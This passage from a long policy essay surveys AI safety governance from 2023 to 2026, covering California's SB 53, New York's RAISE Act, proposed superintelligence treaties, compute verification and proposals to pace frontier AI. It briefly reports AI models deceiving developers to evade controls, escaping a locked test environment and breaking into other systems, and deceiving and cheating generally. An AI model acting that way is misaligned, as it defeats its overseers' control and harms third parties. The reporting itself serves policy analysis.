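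The practical disagreement is about what to do while the evidence is incomplete. Both groups of researchers start with rules that produce more evidence. Casper and his co-authors list 15 goals for such rules, including registering models, having outsiders assess risks and reporting incidents. People who want proof before stricter regulation can accept these rules, and so can people who consider delay dangerous. They will disagree again once the evidence arrives, unless the law states in advance which findings would bring stricter duties.

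### What early warnings cost

Leicht gave a political reason for waiting. Policy organisations had used AI-assisted pathogens as a vivid example of AI risk. They usually hedged their claims, but the hedges were often lost in short meetings and press coverage, leaving some decision-makers more alarmed than the facts justified. When later studies suggested that current models posed limited biological risk, advocates who had relied on the example lost credibility. Leicht feared that officials would then disbelieve better-founded warnings.

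This is one observer's account, and lost credibility is hard to measure. The evidence also changed within months. Bommasani and colleagues quote OpenAI's April 2025 statement that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. In May, Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Neither development shows that models in 2023 were dangerous, but a reasonable warning about future models can be mistaken for a false alarm about present ones. Leicht conceded that his case for waiting is weaker if dangerous abilities arrive suddenly, without smaller disasters first.

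He would have put more effort into expert government bodies such as the AI Safety Institutes, which had met much less opposition than regulation. Jess Whittlestone, an adviser at the British think tank the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, gave related advice in Transformer. By then political interest had fallen sharply. At the Paris summit in early 2025, US vice president JD Vance said, "I'm not here to talk about AI safety."

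Whittlestone suggested that advocates look for policies that reduce AI risk and also serve goals a government already has. Using AI to develop vaccines would appeal to a government that wants innovation, and would help against engineered pathogens. Monitoring what models can do is useful to national security officials. Preparing for a large AI-assisted cyberattack makes sense whatever one thinks about the risk of extinction from AI. Whittlestone said the other benefit must be genuine, and warned against disguising a safety policy as something else.

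The advice works best for measures that cost developers little. A rule that might delay a profitable model for six months is hard to present as a policy for economic growth.

### SB 53

Senator Wiener's new bill used several of the expert group's recommendations. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of the new bill.

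Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework that explains how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, which safeguards it applies and how it protects the model's weights. The framework must also cover the company's internal use of its models. The company chooses its own thresholds and safeguards, but must then follow them. It may change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

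A catastrophe means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

Developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model. A smaller developer's report contains little more than the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must add summaries of its risk assessments and say how far outsiders were involved. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it sets.

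| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, in force since January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered? | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP that cost over $100 million to train | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP, with most duties only for those with revenue above $500 million |
| May a company release a dangerous model? | Not if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remains | Yes, if it follows its own framework |
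| Who checks compliance? | An independent auditor, every year | No compulsory auditor |
| When must it report an incident? | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Which whistleblowers are protected? | Employees, contractors and unpaid safety advisers | Employees who assess or manage the relevant risks |
| What is the maximum fine? | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $1 million per violation |
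| Does a fine require harm? | Yes, or an imminent threat | No |

Most of the incidents that SB 53 requires developers to report involve actual harm, such as a loss of control that injures someone. The exception is a model that, outside a test, deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. If spies copy the weights of a dangerous model and nobody has been hurt yet, the developer doesn't have to report the theft, although this is when a warning would be most useful.

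The whistleblower rules are strong for the people they cover. A covered employee can report that the company poses a "specific and substantial danger" to the public even if it has broken no law. If the employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. But an engineer in another department who discovers the danger but isn't covered must rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects people who report illegal conduct.

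The maximum fine for one violation is less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. SB 1047 would have allowed a fine 20 times as large for a first violation involving a model trained with $200 million of compute. The clause on fines also covers only large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that publishes nothing breaks the law but faces no fine under it.

SB 53 is stricter in one respect, because it lets the attorney general seek a fine when a large developer breaks its own framework, even if nobody is harmed. That gives companies a reason to promise less. A promise to "consider appropriate measures" is hard to break, unlike a promise to stop training when a model passes a particular test.

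#### What legislators removed

*SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists amendments that legislators made to meet opponents' concerns. They removed whistleblower protection for contractors and independent audits, which would have begun in 2030. They cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. They also limited several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm. One change widened the bill by lowering the threshold for a catastrophe, which an earlier analysis by the committee had put at 100 deaths.

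The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups welcomed "meaningful improvements" but still opposed the bill unless legislators amended it further. They wanted companies to have 60 days to correct violations, and they wanted no special whistleblower rules for AI. They also complained that the revenue threshold exempted small companies with dangerous models, and quoted the expert report, which had cautioned against thresholds based on a developer's size. Their criticism of the threshold was reasonable, but their other requests would have weakened the bill.

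Anthropic supported SB 53 because it would turn existing practice into law. The company warned that without such a law, competition could tempt developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. SB 53 included the disclosure rules Anthropic had asked for in 2024, but left liability to existing law.

LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records a final Senate vote of 29 to 8, almost the same as the 30 to 9 vote for SB 1047. The governor signed only SB 53, the weaker bill.

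#### Compliance in 2026

The state's first summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports are not due until January 2027. They will be anonymous and will combine cases, so readers will not learn which company reported what. Meanwhile the public has to rely largely on what developers publish about themselves. Those documents can show that a framework exists, but they are weak evidence that staff follow it.

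Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its promise to pause shows a limit of this approach. If the promise had been in a framework under SB 53, the state could have fined Anthropic for breaking it. But Anthropic could have lawfully deleted the promise first if it published the change and its reasons.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before California had finished SB 53. The original RAISE Act was closer to SB 1047 because it would have stopped companies from releasing unsafe models.

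Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She proposed replacing it with a nearly word-for-word copy of SB 53. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) describes how legislators negotiated some stronger provisions back in. Hochul signed the bill on 19 December after legislators agreed to rewrite it in the new year, and she signed the rewritten version in March 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

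| | RAISE as passed, June 2025 | RAISE as amended, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered? | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP whose compute cost over $100 million | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP, with most duties only for those with revenue above $500 million |
| May a company release an unsafe model? | No | Yes, if it follows its own framework |
| When must it report an incident? | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
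| What is the maximum fine? | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Hochul's concern about specificity was reasonable, because a ban on unsafe models needs a definition of "unsafe". But it doesn't explain why legislators cut the penalties by 90%, since a $10 million fine is as specific as a $1 million fine.

The final law is still somewhat stronger than California's. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* starts the 72-hour clock when a developer has good reason to believe that an incident has happened. A framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" risks, whereas California's law requires a description of how it "approaches" them. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will administer the law. Large developers will fund the office, and they may not operate a frontier model in New York without filing a statement that names their owners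 and contacts. This is registration rather than licensing, because the office does not judge whether the model is safe. Unlike SB 53, the new article has no section on whistleblowers.

### Attempts to override the states

While the states were writing these laws, Congress considered forbidding them. Fisher Phillips' *California Unveils Landmark AI Policy Blueprint* notes that when the expert report came out, Congress was debating a ten-year ban on state AI laws. The House had already passed the ban as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed it on 1 July 2025 by 99 votes to 1. Later that year, Republican leaders tried and failed to attach a similar measure to the annual defence bill.

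On 11 December President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes the order's aim of a "minimally burdensome national standard" in place of "50 discordant State ones". A president can't repeal a state law by order, so overturning one would take a court ruling or an act of Congress. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order.

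Companies have a fair complaint about conflicting state laws. A developer that sells one model nationwide could face several definitions of "frontier model" and different deadlines for reporting the same incident. But the executive order did not set a national standard for frontier safety, so striking down the state laws would have removed their modest duties without replacing them. Bommasani and colleagues describe a similar danger in the history of tobacco, where weaker federal regulation overrode states' efforts to respond to the harm.

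New York reduced the conflict between state laws without Congress by copying California's wording. Tech:NYC (2025), a technology industry group, welcomed the alignment as a step towards less "patchwork policy". LawAI judges that the two laws together are becoming a de facto national standard. California also allowed its Office of Emergency Services to accept an equally strict federal reporting rule in place of the state's own. Pre-emption of state laws came up again in congressional bills in 2026.

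### A first step or a retreat?

Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly, said that the final version proved SB 53 was "merely a first step" and not the limit on regulation that some in the industry wanted. Before these laws, a developer could abandon its safety policy without telling anyone. A large developer in California must now have a safety policy, follow it and explain any important change. New York's office must report every year from 2028 and may recommend changes to the law, which gives legislators a regular opportunity to add requirements.

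Other safety rules also developed slowly. Volvo introduced the modern seat belt in 1959, but the US government did not require belts in new cars until 1968. Bommasani and colleagues use this example but warn that AI is changing many times faster than cars did, so society has much less time.

People who see the laws as a retreat can point out that both states gave up a rule against releasing models that were too dangerous, and kept duties that resemble what leading companies were already doing voluntarily. California legislators also deleted from their bill the audits due in 2030, which would have been the next step. Neither law specifies which disclosures would lead the state to impose stricter rules.

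The laws are an improvement on having no rules, but calling SB 53 a "first step" is generous, because legislators had removed the audits that would have been the second. The lack of reliable tests helps explain why the laws did not ban "unreasonable" risks. Opposition from the companies that would have to comply better explains the loss of the audits, since an auditor can check whether a company followed its own plan without any new science.

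## 2023 to 2026: red lines, bans and treaties

Some advocates wanted governments to go much further than California and New York and ban the most dangerous kinds of AI everywhere. They wanted a rule that nobody may build an AI far more capable than people, or that nobody may cross certain agreed limits. Such a rule is easy to state, but checking whether a rival country is complying and deciding what to do if it isn't are much harder.

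### A global limit on training

In October 2023, seven months after the letter calling for a six-month pause, *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) asked governments to ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. The only exception would be a new international laboratory, which would study how to control advanced AI. Companies working below the cap but above a lower threshold would have to prove that a system was safe before developing it.

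The proposal was meant for the AI safety summit that Britain hosted that November. It called for one major country to impose its own cap, a second summit to consider a treaty six months later, and most of the leading AI powers to sign within a year. None of this happened. The British government instead asked companies to describe their voluntary safety policies, which Miotti and Wasil had already called inadequate. They objected that a policy like Anthropic's lets development continue until testing reveals a danger, and they wanted developers to have to show safety first. But they admitted that experts do not know how to show it, so their rule would have stopped work above the lower threshold until someone worked out how.

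*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) set out the proposal in 14 articles. States would prohibit the development, possession and use of systems trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and regulate those above 10^21. GPT-4's estimated training compute was about 21 times the cap, so governments would have had to withdraw a product already on sale. States would also declare where they kept large numbers of advanced chips. But the treaty left inspection rules and the creation of an enforcement agency to later negotiations, and it set no penalty.

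### Three texts of 2025

Three texts published in the autumn of 2025 differ greatly in how detailed they are. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the UN General Assembly in September, has more than 300 prominent signatories, including 11 former heads of state and ministers. It asks governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or that people must never do with it. The Statement on Superintelligence followed in October, and tens of thousands of people signed it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) then published a full draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work on governance at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction.

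| | Global Call for AI Red Lines | Statement on Superintelligence | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is prohibited? | Uses and behaviours that governments have yet to choose | Developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe, and strong public support | Developing superintelligence, training above 10^24 FLOP, and research that brings superintelligence closer |
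| How would anyone recognise a breach? | Audits, not yet designed | Not stated | Chip inspections, monitoring of data centres, intelligence and whistleblowers |
| Who would act? | National regulators, probably with an international inspectorate | Not stated | A council of the United States and China, or any member state as a last resort |

The Global Call gives examples of red lines but endorses none of them. OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's head of information security could therefore sign it without accepting any particular limit on their companies. The organisers also chose not to centre the text on extinction, because most of the heads of state would then have refused to sign.

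One of the campaign's examples would prohibit any AI system that people cannot shut down immediately if they lose meaningful control of it. Read literally, this would prohibit all open-weight models, since their developers cannot shut down other people's copies. SB 1047's exemption for copies outside the developer's control would not work here, because the rule is meant to prevent a model from running on somebody else's computers.

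The campaign reports that participants at six workshops kept naming the same six dangers, including weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and mass manipulation. Agreeing on the risks does not settle what a rule should require. A commenter from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre that helps run the campaign, wrote under Green-Lowe's essay on orphaned policies that many more people agree on the risks than on the solutions. The commenter still favoured red lines, because even rival states want to avoid the worst outcomes and most AI companies had accepted the principle at Seoul, but conceded that existing red lines were "largely vague" and that nobody could implement them yet.

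The Statement on Superintelligence is clearer about what it would forbid, but a test could show that a system is superintelligent only after someone had built it, when the ban would already have failed. The Statement would keep the ban until there is "broad scientific consensus" on safety and "strong public buy-in". A law would have to specify how many scientists must agree and who would survey them.

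Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit capabilities directly, but nobody can measure these before training, so they limit the steps that lead to superintelligence. Their draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, a capability no inspector could safely test. It also presumes that anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so inspectors would only have to measure the training.

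Training above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal. Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and could use only techniques on an approved list. Smaller training runs would need no permission. The limit for the ban is a hundredth of the compute at which California's disclosure law covers a model, and between 50 and 100 models already exceeded it in mid-2025. People could keep using those models but could not train them much further.

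Within 120 days, governments would also have to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s into a declared facility. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025 and, at an optimistic but realistic speed, perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. A hidden cluster of that size would be too slow for a prohibited training run, because it would need a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24.

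Better training methods would make small clusters more dangerous. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. After three years, a model that used to take 10^24 FLOP would take a 27th of that, about 3.7 × 10^22, and the same 16 chips could train it in four weeks. The draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training and better AI chips. Its drafters call restricting research "normally a bad idea", but they see no other way to keep the limits effective.

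### How one state could check another

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) notes that the political feasibility of an agreement can depend on whether states can tell if others are complying. Marsh, in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, writes that an agreement between the United States and China could collapse if either side suspected the other of hiding chips or of using declared chips for forbidden training.

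A state would first locate the other's chips. The largest data centres, with the equivalent of more than 100,000 H100s, are hard to hide because of their size and power consumption. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find sites with 10,000, are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. Enforcing their own limit of 16 H100s would depend on sales records, informers and each government's honesty in searching its own territory.

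New chips are easier to track because TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced AI processors, and ASML in the Netherlands makes all the machines that print their finest features. But China is building its own supply chain, so tracking will probably get harder.

The next step is to find out what the declared chips are doing. With 2025 methods, chips need to exchange much more data to train a large model than to run a finished one. Inspectors could therefore connect the chips with slow cables, which would let a data centre serve customers but not train a large new model.

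Under a more precise method, the operator declares every job the chips perform. Devices outside the chips record the data passing between them. Inspectors then rerun some of the jobs on separate, secure computers to see whether the results match, so neither country has to trust the other's chips.

Inspectors would need to rerun only a sample of jobs. If they check a random 1%, and a cheating operator has falsely declared 500 pieces of a training run as ordinary work, the chance that they miss all 500 is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. If the operator needs only 50 false declarations, the chance rises to about 60%. The calculation assumes that a rerun always exposes a false declaration and that the recording devices capture every job, and a state with a capable intelligence service would try to make both assumptions false.

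If an agreement allowed some powerful models and banned others, inspectors would also need to know which model a data centre was running. Otherwise a developer could submit a weaker model for testing and use a stronger one. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) predicts that basic methods for identifying models will be available soon, but warns that existing chips may not be secure against a well-funded state. It adds that AI capabilities are still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them.

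Research is the hardest thing to check, because a few people can work on a better training method with ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues propose that inspectors interview researchers and track where they work. They estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to make this possible for the best-known people.

AI systems can now do some of this research themselves. As of August 2025, according to the draft, existing models were not obviously capable of advancing superintelligence much just by running. Anthropic has since announced that it has met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on expected models and its overall pace. If the models in an approved data centre can invent better training methods, inspectors will have to check what those models are working on, as well as whether anyone is training a new one. Scher and colleagues had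 warned that this would require much more invasive controls.

#### How ready the methods are

In late 2025, tamper-resistant monitoring built into the chips was probably two to five years away. Until it exists, inspectors would have to stay in the data centres or make sure the chips were switched off. Equipment fitted to existing data centres could be ready sooner, and *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) proposes such a system.

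Some parts of AI verification are already in trials. In July 2026, AI company employees asked for tools to pace AI development. Amodo then described its own pilot in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. The pilot records network traffic and reruns jobs on a rack of Nvidia chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring and publishes the results, including failures. Both projects are small compared with a data centre of 100,000 chips.

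Very few people work on technology for verifying AI treaties. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a workshop in Berkeley where about 40 people from companies, universities and non-profits planned the technology. It calls the field "still tiny" and short of money and skilled staff, and reports that mainland China has essentially no community working on treaty verification. The lack of technical methods clearly holds back these treaties, but it is partly a result of funders' and governments' priorities, since they could have paid for far more research.

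An inspectorate would also have trouble hiring. AMC Insights (2026) puts the pay of international nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. AI inspectors would also have a harder judgement to make. Finding sarin proves a violation because it has no civilian use, but the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon.

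### Objections to a ban

Someone can accept that superintelligence would be extremely dangerous and still reject a treaty, because the case for one also requires that a treaty be the best way to avert catastrophe and that governments must adopt it now. The MIRI draft takes up the argument of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) finds that the book argues for these two further claims far less fully than for the danger itself.

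Scher and colleagues argue for acting early because chips are spreading, training is becoming more efficient, and governments may start building secret facilities. These are good reasons to prepare the inspections now. Whether to stop training now depends more on how soon one expects superintelligence. People who expect it in 30 years will see little reason to give up useful AI in the meantime.

American politicians often object that China would keep developing AI during a US pause. Vice President Vance has asked whether a pause would leave Americans "enslaved" to Chinese-controlled AI. The objection is strong against a pause by the US alone, since Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. It is weaker against an agreement that binds both countries and lets each inspect the other, though inspections only help if both governments want to stop.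 People at the Berkeley workshop disagreed about how much a working inspection system would change leaders' decisions, since governments currently seem to think the benefits of faster AI are worth the risk.

Marsh suggests starting with an agreement to share information about AI progress and inspect each other's large data centres, without limiting anyone's training. He is less sure about strengthening the American lead through measures such as export controls, because a bigger lead might make China more willing to negotiate or the United States less willing. The same kind of doubt held back Muehlhauser's grantmaking.

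Enforcement is a problem even if the United States and China both sign. Under the MIRI draft, a surprise inspection needs the consent of the whole Executive Council, which at first consists of those two countries, so either could veto an inspection of its own secret site. Each could still use spies and satellites, which the draft forbids the other to interfere with, but these are least useful against small sites, which are the hardest to find.

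As a last resort, the draft would allow a state to sabotage or bomb a facility if it had "credible evidence" that someone there was trying to build superintelligence. Force would come after measures such as sanctions, or immediately in an emergency. The attacking state would judge the evidence itself, and the council would review the attack afterwards. Since the council needs consensus to act, the United States or China could block a finding against itself. A mistaken strike on a nuclear-armed country could cause the kind of catastrophe the treaty is meant to prevent.

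Scher and colleagues reply that states already use force this way, as Israel and the United States did against Iranian nuclear sites in 2025, and that written conditions would make abuse less likely. They also acknowledge that the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons did not stop India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea from acquiring them. The world has so far survived those failures, but the drafters think it would not survive one superintelligence, so their treaty would have to work much better than the nuclear treaty it is modeled on.

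Others fear the power a ban would create. Two governments would control the limits on AI everywhere, and their inspectors would keep track of scientists. The drafters answer that without a treaty, perhaps one to ten people at a private company could control superintelligence, a far greater concentration of power. This is a good answer for anyone who expects superintelligence soon, but someone who doubts that it is coming would see only the two governments' new powers. Disagreement about whether superintelligence is coming soon therefore leads to disagreement about the treaty.

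### What governments had agreed by late 2026

Governments had begun to use some of the advocates' language by the end of 2026. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and the Chinese account called for keeping AI "always under human control". According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI…* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an agreement that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included this agreement. Axios had reported in September that the two countries would hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for incidents.

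Neither government has defined control. An officer who has ten seconds to approve each target an AI selects is taking part in the decision, but probably not in the sense most people have in mind. The leaders also did not specify which systems the promise covers or how either country would check that the other was keeping it. A channel for incidents could be useful without these details, since it only requires each side to answer the other's calls.

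Britain has proposed a broader plan. Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reported in September that the prime minister was offering Britain as an honest broker. On 30 November Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" for the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to notice when it goes wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should be confident that AI is a force for good.

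The second and third guardrails resemble duties in the European code of practice, so drafters could start from existing text. The first requires something that nobody can yet guarantee. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports a warning from Britain's AI Security Institute that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. Burnham has not said whether a developer would have to stop if it could not meet the first guardrail, and he has named no threshold, penalty or enforcing body.

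Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the British government wants an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law. In 2023, Miotti and Wasil had proposed that one country adopt a cap first and then offer it to others as a treaty. Britain's approach avoids putting its own companies at a disadvantage, but it means negotiating without a tested national rule to copy.

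The AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. It could, for example, define the ability to step in as being able to stop every copy of a model within a minute. Governments would still have to agree on which developers must meet that standard, who may inspect them, and what happens to those that fail.

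## July to December 2026: what would it mean to pace AI development?

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of rival AI companies published an open letter asking the US government to help them prepare to slow AI down. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, both signed. By early December they were disagreeing in public about how to measure AI progress.

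### A request for tools

A week before the letter, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into other companies' systems, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

Pacing AI development means limiting how fast capabilities advance, without necessarily stopping them. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement of a few sentences, says that leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. It says society may need "the option to buy time", but that no company or country wants to slow down alone and there is no way yet to slow everyone together. The signers therefore asked the government to support international work on the technology and institutions that would let people "deliberately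 pace the frontier" of automated AI research.

At launch, 1,134 AI staff had signed a letter asking the US for a way to pace AI (Stan, 2026). A day later, it had more than 1,200 signers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. The letter did not ask anyone to slow down yet, which is its main difference from the pause letter of 2023.

People who wanted quite different things could sign the letter. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collects their reasons in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. Leo Gao of OpenAI thinks survival depends on slowing the race. A colleague who posts as viemccoy opposes stopping and promised to "fight to ensure we don't pause forever". Dean Ball, who had argued for regulating companies instead of models and has since joined OpenAI, doesn't know whether a slowdown will ever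 be necessary, but thinks having no plan for one would be negligent.

The request also put little burden on the signers' employers. A tool that binds every company removes the disadvantage of slowing down alone, and asking for one doesn't require them to change anything in the meantime.

By a count that Mowshowitz reproduces, 546 of the signatures came from Anthropic (about 9.8% of its staff, going by LinkedIn numbers), 350 from OpenAI (3.3%) and 199 from Google, including DeepMind (1.9%). xAI was conspicuously missing. Many of the signers were senior. The letter is good evidence that worry about automated research is common among leading researchers at several companies, but weak evidence of what most employees think.

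### The price of ambiguity

Nate Soares of MIRI, whose researchers drafted a treaty against superintelligence, reviewed the letter clause by clause. He was glad it existed but thought it badly understated the danger. His best example is the phrase "emerging risks". A member of Congress may take it to mean models that break out of test environments, while many signers mean machines that could displace humanity. Soares thinks better security and oversight would be futile against the second danger. He wishes the signers had asked for "the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control".

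Mowshowitz agreed with that sentence and accepted that the wording was "maximally ambiguous on purpose". He defended the wording, arguing that "stop" would have lost many signers and that the preparation is worth doing on either reading. Soares had also complained about a reference to existing work on monitoring model releases, which he saw as an attempt by the companies to protect themselves. Mowshowitz thought it was meant to persuade the White House by presenting the request as a continuation of its own policy.

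Mowshowitz has the better case for the first stage of the work, since any agreement needs ways to locate chips and check what they are used for. After that, the two aims need different tools. Inspectors enforcing a stop have to establish that nobody is running a large training job. A slower pace is harder to check, though it sounds more moderate, because inspectors have to tell permitted training from forbidden training and judge how much better each new model is.

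Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, pointed out that the signers had not described the interventions they had in mind or given evidence that would convince lawmakers. According to Mowshowitz, Fist advised that policy should focus on frontier development and on serious, irreversible harms, and should avoid disadvantaging careful labs. Fist would start by building the government's ability to monitor AI development, requiring more transparency, and enforcing export controls on chips. The institute has published 23 recommendations, including some on the staff and budget of CAISI, the government's testing body. It says the field still lacks a consensus strategy.

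These first steps make sense under almost any later policy, so taking them does little to decide which policy to choose. Mowshowitz supported them but warned against stopping there, because diplomacy takes time.

One reader of his post doubted that the letter would change anything. The reader argued that the US government does not want to cede decisions about a key military technology to international bodies, and that physicists who signed letters against nuclear weapons had little influence either. Another reader, who sometimes speaks to policymakers, found such letters very useful because officials are aware that they don't know what matters, and a credible public signal helps them justify acting.

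### Amodei's plan

Six weeks after the letter, Anthropic's chief executive proposed a way to carry it out. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) began with a persistent question about the pause letter, what anyone would do with the extra time. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, and compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and attack computer networks, so researchers can now study those failures directly. He believes slowing down could greatly reduce the risk if it provided "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability.

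This is an answer to the old doubt about whether delay helps or harms, provided the companies use the time for safety research.

Amodei's September plan had three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the access of an employee, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits, and governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian states. In November he turned the plan into an outline for a US law. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, summarises its five parts, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

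1. A company assesses the risks each time it starts training a frontier model or using one internally, and discloses serious incidents.
2. The government or licensed testers examine the models, and can block a release or further training.
3. Outside evaluators work inside the company, as supervisors do in some banks.
4. A company waits before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
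5. Above certain capability thresholds, a company may not train or deploy a model unless safety and security have improved to match.

The wait is the most definite part of the plan. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026) reports that Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days, although Anthropic adopted only 14. The wait is meant to stop a new model from immediately speeding up work on its successor, which would then speed up work on the one after that.

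#### How much time a wait would buy

A 60-day wait delays progress by much less than 60 days, because researchers keep working with the previous model. Suppose a company's research goes 25% faster with its new model than with the old one. The work it does in 60 days with the old model would have taken 60 ÷ 1.25 = 48 days with the new one, so the wait delays the research by 12 days.

The effect accumulates over several generations of models. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) applies the rule to a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group that studies how fast AI might advance. In that model, a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait delays it by 37. The 126-day delay is about a third of the shorter period Amodei hoped for, though the exact figures depend on the forecasting model's assumptions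 about how fast AI-driven research would go.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds Anthropic's 14 days so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. He had earlier compared AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing down is not enough and the driver has to stop. He optimistically assumes that superintelligence is six generations of models away once AI systems begin improving themselves. Even if Anthropic waited the full 14 days at each generation, the total delay would be only 84 days.

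Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. According to Parekh, he estimates that American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. If Gould and Bostock are roughly right, a 60-day wait would use up about four months of that lead. The United States could probably stay ahead despite this, but not through the year or two that Amodei wants, unless China slowed down too or export controls held it back.

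#### What counts as improving the next model

Anthropic's voluntary version of the waiting period lets a new model work on safety and security, but not on research "aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". To improve security, an engineer might ask the model to repair the software that monitors a training cluster, and the repair might also speed up training and help produce a better successor. A law would also have to cover a model that is almost finished, since a company could otherwise use it for research just before training ends and the waiting period begins.

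Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, address this problem for a related rule, a limit on the compute that companies spend on improving capabilities. They want a definition that slows progress when enforced, that companies cannot evade by relabelling their work, and that reasonable experts would apply in the same way. Counting everything an AI company does as a capabilities activity would meet all three conditions, but they prefer to exempt some safety work and some services to outside customers, because they want companies to spend their remaining compute on safety and outsiders to keep access to the models. In doubtful cases they would count the work as capabilities research.

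That rule is sensible for large computing jobs but suits the waiting period less well, because it treats work that needs little compute as negligible, and one good idea from a new model may need hardly any.

#### The charge of regulatory capture

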